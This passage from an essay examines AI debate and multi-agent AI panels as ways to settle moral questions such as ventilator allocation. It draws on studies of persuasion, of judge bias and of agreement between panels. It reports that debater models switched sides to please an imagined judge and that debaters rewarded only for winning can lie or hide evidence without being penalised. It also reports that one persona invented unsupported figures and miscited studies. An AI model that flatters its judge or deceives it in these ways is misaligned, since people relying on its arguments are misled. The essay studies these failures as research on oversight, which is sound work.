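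Everyone must also be allowed to question any assertion, but in the usual format only the two debaters reply to each other. Zaghouani proposes letting participants in an AI-assisted discussion challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each person would get about three challenges per round, with a few more for people whose views have little support in the group. The system would check whether someone's contribution shaped a clause by writing the text again without that contribution and seeing what changes. Nobody has tested the full proposal yet, but an AI debate could use something similar. Patients could read the transcript and submit objections, which the debaters would have to answer before the judge decides.

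People can only object to what they understand. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a European project that checked documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations for readers such as migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. Between 92% and 96% of the sentences needed simplifying. AI systems can do much of the simplifying and can help people write down their own objections. But the essay on AI mediation warns that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English, and the group's result would then reflect their views less accurately.

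Speakers can be more equal in an AI debate than in a hospital meeting. In the meeting, a consultant with thirty years' experience can easily out-argue patient B's sister, even if she gets as many turns. For an AI debate, developers can use two copies of one model, which have the same knowledge and skill. However, only the debaters are equal. The judge may be unable to follow either of them, and the sister has even less chance of contradicting them than she had of contradicting the consultant.

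The rule against deceit is the hardest to keep, because experimenters routinely tell a debater which answer to defend. A more workable rule would let a debater argue for an assigned position but forbid it from stating false facts or concealing evidence it has. The reward for winning doesn't enforce even this rule, since a debater isn't penalized for a lie that neither its opponent nor the judge detects.

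Finally, ideal argument has no fixed end, whereas AI debates stop after a set number of turns and the Habermas Machine stopped after one round of critiques. But if a patient raises an objection to the hospital's rule after the verdict, and neither debater had thought of it, the hospital can run the debate again with that objection included. The earlier verdict should carry no extra weight just because it came first.

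### Debaters who only want to win

Even with all these rules, each debater tries to win, which is strategic action in Habermas's sense. It seems odd to expect an undistorted exchange between them.

Courts appear to reach impartial judgments even though a defence lawyer tries to get her client acquitted whatever she privately thinks of him, and the prosecutor wants a conviction. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas said that he had once regarded court proceedings as strategic action, but that Alexy had persuaded him to treat legal argument as a special case of practical discourse. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he explained that the parties' motives need not matter if, from the judge's perspective, what they say contributes to an impartial judgment.

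The same defence can be made of AI debate. A debater trained to win will search for weaknesses in its opponent's case more thoroughly than a polite colleague would. Only the judge has to be open to reasons, and she may hear better ones because neither side aims to be agreeable. The critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for getting solutions rejected helped to keep their judge reliable.

But a strategic debater uses whatever works, whether or not it is a good argument, as that critic did with its long objections. If one debater exploits a judge's prejudice, the other may find it easier to change the subject than to challenge the judge.

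Opponents can also both benefit from leaving something out. Suppose one system has to defend the queue and the other the survival ranking. A lottery might avoid the worst objections to both. A sincere participant would tell the judge this, but neither system gains by doing so.

Courts use rules as well as rivalry to deal with these problems. In many countries a prosecutor must hand over evidence that helps the defendant. Lawyers may not knowingly make false statements to the court, and witnesses who lie commit a crime. The judge usually has to give reasons, which a higher court can examine. An AI debate with only two debaters, a judge and a reward for winning has none of these protections.

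With comparable protections, I think strategic debaters could give a judge a fair hearing of both sides. She might be better informed than if she had listened to two sincere people who were worse at finding each other's mistakes. But it would be a fair hearing only for her. The debaters cannot accept a rule on behalf of patients A and B, and reasons that convince the judge might not convince the patients. The debate would come closer to Habermas's standard only if everyone affected heard it as a judge and they all found the same side's reasons convincing.

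### Agreement that comes from persuasive skill

Even if everyone affected judged the debate and all agreed, they might have agreed because the AI systems were so persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

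The systems may have persuaded people without tricking them, since good reasons are persuasive too and an AI system may know more of them than a canvasser does. Habermas's standard allows only the better argument to move people, so it matters whether they responded to the reasons or to something else. Suppose an AI system and a canvasser give the same facts and arguments for a charity, and the AI system gets three times as many donations. The extra donors must have responded to something other than those facts and arguments, perhaps the system's tone or the way it tailored its appeal to each person.

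In an AI debate, both sides can have this persuasive skill, so some of its effects may cancel out, but the Habermas Machine has no opponent. Tessler said that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024), a post on a blog about choosing citizens by lot. However, a system that selects statements by how likely people are to endorse them may come to favour persuasive wording even if nobody intended it.

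To test for one kind of undue influence, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that had seen more statements leaning towards the majority moved further in that direction, and found no clear relationship. In the citizens' assembly, they also found no clear sign that opinion had followed a slant in the system's statements. These results make crude bias less likely, but the checks only covered which side a statement favoured. A statement in the middle can still be worded so pleasantly that people stop thinking about what they disagree on.

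### Panels of models that already agree

Developers could avoid persuading people by having several AI systems discuss a moral question among themselves. If the systems all came to agree, someone might take this as a sign of what ideal debaters would accept. Flechtner tested whether such discussions resemble human ones. Groups of five AI agents discussed topics from twelve real citizens' assemblies, one topic at a time, and answered the same survey as the human participants before and after. Flechtner ran each topic five times with every pairing of eleven model combinations and three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,980 runs. A third of these had no discussion and served as a baseline.

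The agents scored almost as high as people in a European deliberation for giving reasons, showing respect and engaging with others, averaging 2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their views were much less diverse. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between participants' survey answers.

| Participants | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|
| People in citizens' assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
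| AI agents told only to deliberate | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| AI agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate | 6.5 | 6.8 |

People started far apart and came slightly closer together, while the agents started about a third as far apart and moved slightly further apart. With detailed instructions, the agents' Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. The agents improved most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, where values matter more. With so few topics, this difference could be due to chance.

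Some of the similarity is unsurprising, because in most runs the five agents were the same model with the same instructions, and Flechtner had turned off the setting that makes a model's answers vary at random. Yet groups that mixed models from different companies reached a diversity of only about 9.5. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, which may be why the models bring similar views to a discussion.

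Flechtner then gave the agents different outlooks, based on clusters of real answers from the citizens' assemblies. One persona blamed Swiss healthcare costs on the profits of private insurers and wanted contributions to depend on income. The personas raised diversity to 27.7, higher than among people, but the index did not improve. People who deliberated came closer together on policies more than on the considerations behind them, whereas the agents came closer on considerations and their agreement about policies hardly changed. An agent told to hold a view may keep to the policies that go with it, whatever the others say. This test covered only sixty discussions on three topics, and specially trained models might do better.

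These results make agreement within a panel of models weak evidence of what people would accept. If five agents all endorse the survival ranking, they may have tested it against every serious objection or favoured it from the start. Having one agent play a man with chronic lung disease adds his objection to the discussion, but the agent's consent doesn't show that the man himself could accept being ranked last.

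## Testing a moral debate without an answer key

When five AI agents agree on a moral question about a ventilator, nobody can look up whether they are right. Researchers can still test the debate by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as who speaks first, and checking whether the verdict changes. A verdict that depends on speaking order is unreliable whether the standard is independent truth or idealized agreement, so tests like this work under either standard.

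The group that later compared human and AI judges tried this approach in October 2025, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*.

### Four debaters and 145 questions

The researchers started with 300 questions. Most were short scenarios that asked what someone should do, and 50 asked for opinions, for example on whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and counted each model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

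This made the models' beliefs easier to identify, but it probably removed many of the hardest questions. Some of the remaining questions are easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have.

Each pair of models debated every question in two formats, each with three rounds. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at the same time and see each other's arguments only in the next round. The researchers also ran consultancies. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge throughout.

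Before each sequential debate or consultancy, one model chose which side to defend. The researchers described the judge to it as someone likely to reject its belief. For example, they would tell a model that put duty above revenge that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The real judge had no such character, and the researchers told it to be objective.

The models often switched to the side that the imaginary judge would like, but they did so much less when the researchers didn't describe the judge. In both debate and consultancy, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times.

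Speaking second was a clear advantage. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would be expected to win about 145 of them and would have only about a 4% chance of winning 160 or more. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more often than chance could plausibly explain.

The researchers compared how persuasive the models were using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini scored −88.3. o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini, with each model arguing both sides of every question. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it.

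Another model, GPT-5-chat, then compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, without knowing which one matched the debater's belief. It tended to rate the arguments *against* the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also rated them as more aggressive slightly more often, picking them as the less aggressive of the pair 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027).

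### Sincere debaters can be wrong

The researchers say these results support the central claim of AI debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They count a debater as lying when it argues against its own belief, whether or not that belief is true, and debaters were less persuasive when they did this. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort, which might explain why the insincere arguments seemed to be of higher quality.

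I doubt the ratings support the claim very strongly. The two debaters always take opposite sides, so one can be sincere and the other insincere only when they hold the same belief. If two language models share a belief, the judge, which is also a language model, probably shares it too. The sincere debater may then win because the judge already agreed with it before the debate.

The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. On average, it chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates (24 verdicts per question), 85.9% in sequential debates (12 verdicts) and 77.7% in consultancies (8 verdicts). Coin tosses would give about 58%, 61% and 64%, because one side usually wins more than half of a small number of tosses. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The judge might also have been consistent because one side had better arguments,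 and the verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Even if sincerity makes a debater more persuasive, a sincere debater can be wrong. A model that had learned from prejudiced texts to put disabled patients last for ventilators might argue for that rule more persuasively than against it. The researchers would need to know which moral answers are true to find out whether sincere debaters usually defend them.

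The models' tendency to switch sides is a problem under both standards. If a debater defends whatever the judge already thinks, its choice of side gives no reason to believe that the judge's opinion is true or that anyone else could accept it.

### Two AI panels and 32 ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had panels of AI personas debate a ventilator shortage. In the scenario, a regional health system in England expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours but has only 32 machines. Six personas, all played by o3, made opening statements, replied to each other and voted by secret ballot on four rules. All four rules start by ranking patients by their predicted chance of survival.

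The second panel kept four personas from the first but replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a legal arbiter and a Kantian deontologist.

| Rule | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess patients every 48 hours and reassign ventilators from those who get worse | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| Break ties for the last ventilator with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and front-line health staff | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
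| Never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| Give essential workers extra points, and reassign ventilators as in the first rule | None | None |

Both panels chose the same rule by four votes to two, but three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes (Zohny's abstract says all four did). The abstract also calls the winning rule a lottery, which is misleading because the rule ranks patients by prognosis and draws lots only for ties.

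On the first panel, the consequentialist calculated that reassigning ventilators would save six to nine more lives. On the second, the legal arbiter warned that English law did not support this. The consequentialist then added figures for the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff leaving, and reached the opposite conclusion. It gave no data for these figures, and Zohny calls its reasoning "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist cited two studies inaccurately. A judge who considered only how well it argued could easily miss these errors.

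Zohny concludes that the moral perspectives on a panel can change how it decides. That is plausible, but each panel met only once, and the model's settings allowed its answers to vary, so the same six personas might have voted differently in a second meeting.

Two different panels chose the winning rule, but one model played every persona, and Zohny warns that the result may reflect that model's own tendencies.

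### What agreement between panels can prove

Suppose two panels really are independent. They use different models and have no contact, and an error by one doesn't make the same error by the other more likely. They answer many yes-or-no moral questions, each of which has one correct answer, and each panel is right with probability *a*. The panels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

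*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Accuracy of each panel | Both right | Both wrong | They agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 4% | 64% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 90.5% | 0.3% |

Panels that are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of the questions, and so do panels that are right 20% of the time. Someone who knows only how often the panels agree can't tell which kind they are. Adding more panels doesn't help, because reversing every answer in the answer key would change each panel's accuracy from *a* to 1 − *a* without changing how often the panels agree.

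A shared prejudice could cause a panel to be right only 20% of the time if the questions all concern the same group. That figure may sound unrealistic, because such a panel would be useful to anyone who did the opposite of what it recommended. Copies of one model needn't be independent, and could agree on everything at any level of accuracy.

Pressure to agree can lower accuracy. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus on factual questions, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time and judges in the majority only 5.1%. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

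Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two people give different answers on a test, at least one has made a mistake, but if they give all the same answers, their score could be anything from 0% to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry as the basis of a method for checking AI judges. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the method to detect, without an answer key, when at least one judge must be less accurate than the user requires.

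For two panels, the calculation is short. Let *d* be the share of yes-or-no questions on which they disagree, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. Exactly one panel is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ add up to *d* + 2*b*. Their average error is therefore

(*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 = *d*/2 + *b* ≥ *d*/2

If the two panels disagree on 32% of the questions, their average error rate is at least 16%. A hospital that requires both panels to be 90% accurate therefore knows that at least one does not meet that standard. This holds whether or not the panels are independent.

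The same reasoning applies to a judge that gives different verdicts on the same question. In the simultaneous debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 15.5% of the judge's verdicts went against the side it chose more often on that question. If every question had one right answer, at least 15.5% of its verdicts were wrong. Its accuracy could still have been anywhere from 15.5% to 84.5%, so the experiment couldn't show that the judge was accurate.

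Like Condorcet's theorem, this arithmetic works under either standard. But if the standard is idealized agreement and people would never agree on a question even under ideal conditions, there is no right answer for either panel to miss. Disagreement between the panels therefore shows only that some questions lack a single right answer or that the panels don't reliably find it.

### The ventilator debate under each standard

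Suppose the hospital asks two AI systems to debate whether it should always give an available ventilator to the patient more likely to survive. It has to decide what to ask the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* asked its judges both who made "the more convincing case" and what "the right stance" was. A judge might find one debater more convincing and still think the rule it defended is unjust. Neither question asks whether the people affected could accept the rule.

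Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested how much instructions matter by having pairs of AI models discuss 1,000 everyday conflicts from an internet forum and decide who was to blame. The default instructions gave priority to finding the correct verdict. When the instructions gave agreement equal weight, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. When the instructions gave priority to convincing the opponent, agreement fell considerably. If the hospital wants an agreement, it therefore can't rely on simply asking for one, and turning the debate into a contest may make agreement harder to reach.

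The hospital could design the debate in these two ways.

| | Independent truth | Idealized agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instruction | Decide whether the rule is just, even if most people would reject it | Decide whether you could accept the rule for reasons that everyone else affected could share |
| Reward for debaters | Depends on the verdict of judges who have checked their claims, with a penalty for false statements | Depends on the group that finds the rule hardest to accept, with the same penalty |
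| Participants | Judges who tend to make different mistakes, with patients as witnesses | Everyone affected, or people who can speak for them, as judges |
| Stopping rule | Stop when new arguments no longer change the verdict | Stop when nobody affected has an unanswered objection |
| Sign of failure | Separate panels reach opposite verdicts | An affected group still rejects the rule, or people accept it for incompatible reasons |

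In both designs, the hospital may have to decide before the debate can properly end, and it should then treat the result as provisional. The reward for agreement also gives people a reason to exaggerate their objections.

In an example with invented figures, 40 judges hear the debate, and 10 of them have a chronic lung disease. The survival ranking wins support from 27 of the other 30, but from only 2 of the 10 with lung disease.

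If the standard is independent truth, the 29 votes out of 40 for the ranking are some evidence that it is just. The hospital still has to ask whether the patients noticed something the others missed, or whether their own interests influenced them. If the standard is idealized agreement, the ranking has failed so far, because most of the people who would lose under it don't accept it.

The debaters then change the rule so that it counts only a patient's chance of surviving intensive care and settles close cases by lottery. Now 25 of the 30 judges and 9 of the 10 patients support it. Someone looking for agreement should see this as progress, although the hospital still has to hear why the other six people refuse. The result may be less convincing to someone looking for independent truth, since judges could prefer the new rule only because it offers something to both sides.

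### Changing the order, the opinions and the judges

The order in which people speak does not affect whether a rule is just or whether everyone could accept it. A hospital can therefore test a debate by running it in both orders. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses this method, keeping the models, questions and rules the same. It describes a bias involving the first speaker, but in the 2025 debates the second speaker had the advantage. Developers therefore have to test their own system.

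Order can also affect whether debaters agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed in the first round on 66% of the conflicts when the models gave their verdicts independently. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict when the models answered independently, but it readily followed Claude's when it spoke second. Anyone who saw only the 90% figure might have thought that the two models had similar moral views.

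Suppose the hospital runs 100 debates in each order, and the survival ranking wins 70 when its defender speaks second but only 40 when its defender speaks first. If the ranking is just, the judge is wrong in 30 debates when the defender speaks second and 60 when the defender speaks first, or 45% of the time overall. If the ranking is unjust, the judge is wrong 55% of the time. So the hospital can tell that it shouldn't rely on this judge even if it doesn't know whether the ranking is just.

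Judges' starting opinions are harder to use as a test, because a person with good reasons for her view may be right to keep it. If two groups of judges start on opposite sides and move closer together after hearing the debate, the arguments may have persuaded them. If they move further apart, they are probably using the debate to confirm what they already thought.

Carro and colleagues ran a test of this kind on factual questions by instructing AI judges to start with either a true or a false belief about a topic. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges that started with the true belief, the share choosing the correct statement rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after a debate. Among those that started with the false belief, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The gap between the groups grew from about 78 percentage points to 85, and the researchers could have measured it without knowing which belief was true. Gemini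 2.5 Pro judges did better, with debate raising the share of correct choices from 3.5% to 20.2% among those that started with the false belief.

A hospital can also change the judges. In the same experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the panel was seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. This suggests that a mixed panel is a better check on a verdict, but researchers would need an answer key to show that this holds for moral questions.

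If the standard is independent truth, the hospital can ignore a judge who makes obvious mistakes. But under idealized agreement, if the judge is affected by the rule, the hospital still needs to know whether she could accept it. It can correct her mistakes and ask again, but it can't replace her with someone easier to convince.

### New arguments and later opinions

A verdict should also withstand new arguments. Besides rerunning the debate when a patient objects, the hospital could ask people who took no part in it for the best objection nobody raised, and test the verdict against it too. If the verdict keeps changing, it is neither superassertible nor an agreement that would last. Even if it survives twenty new objections, the next one might change it.

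Some changes to a debate should not affect the verdict, such as repeating an old argument in new words or making it twice as long without adding a reason. A judge who changes her verdict because of them is responding to something other than reasons.

But a judge could pass all these tests by always favouring the survival ranking, whatever anyone says. The hospital therefore also has to change facts that should affect the verdict. It might tell the judge that the scores can't distinguish the patients' chances, or that they systematically underrate disabled people. If the judge still gives the same verdict for the same reasons, that consistency is a fault. People who disagree about the ranking can usually agree that these facts are relevant, so they can use this test without first settling the main question.

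Moral questions on which opinion has since changed may look like a substitute for an answer key. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilize people it considered "feeble-minded". Hardly anyone would defend that law today. Researchers could test whether an AI debate limited to the arguments and evidence of 1927 would reject it.

Current models are unsuitable for testing debates from the past because their training data includes later texts, and instructing them to disregard what came later doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, a model trained only on English texts published before 1930. In an experiment with 240 people, those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined than those who used a current model to think that people were more moral in the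 past. *ProgressGym* (2024) provides dated historical texts that could help researchers test debates from other periods.

Talkie is much smaller than current models and worse at keeping track of a long conversation. If it failed to identify what was wrong with the Virginia law, the reason might only be its limited debating ability. Yakura and colleagues also warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. Historical texts leave out many voices, and few of the people the state could sterilize ever published anything. Their absence matters for independent truth because they had evidence about the harm, and for idealized agreement because they had a right to object.

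Even a perfect reconstruction would only show whether the debate's verdict matches later opinion. Someone who believes in independent truth also has to argue that later opinion is closer to the truth. A defender of idealized agreement has to show that people changed their minds because of good arguments, not just because the Nazis had made sterilization laws disreputable. Both can probably do this for the sterilization debate, but they would be relying on a moral judgment they already hold.

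Researchers should also include cases in which the reformers' view prevailed. In the 1920s, compulsory sterilization and women's right to vote in US national elections were both fairly new. A system that opposed every recent reform would appear to judge sterilization well but would be wrong about women's suffrage.
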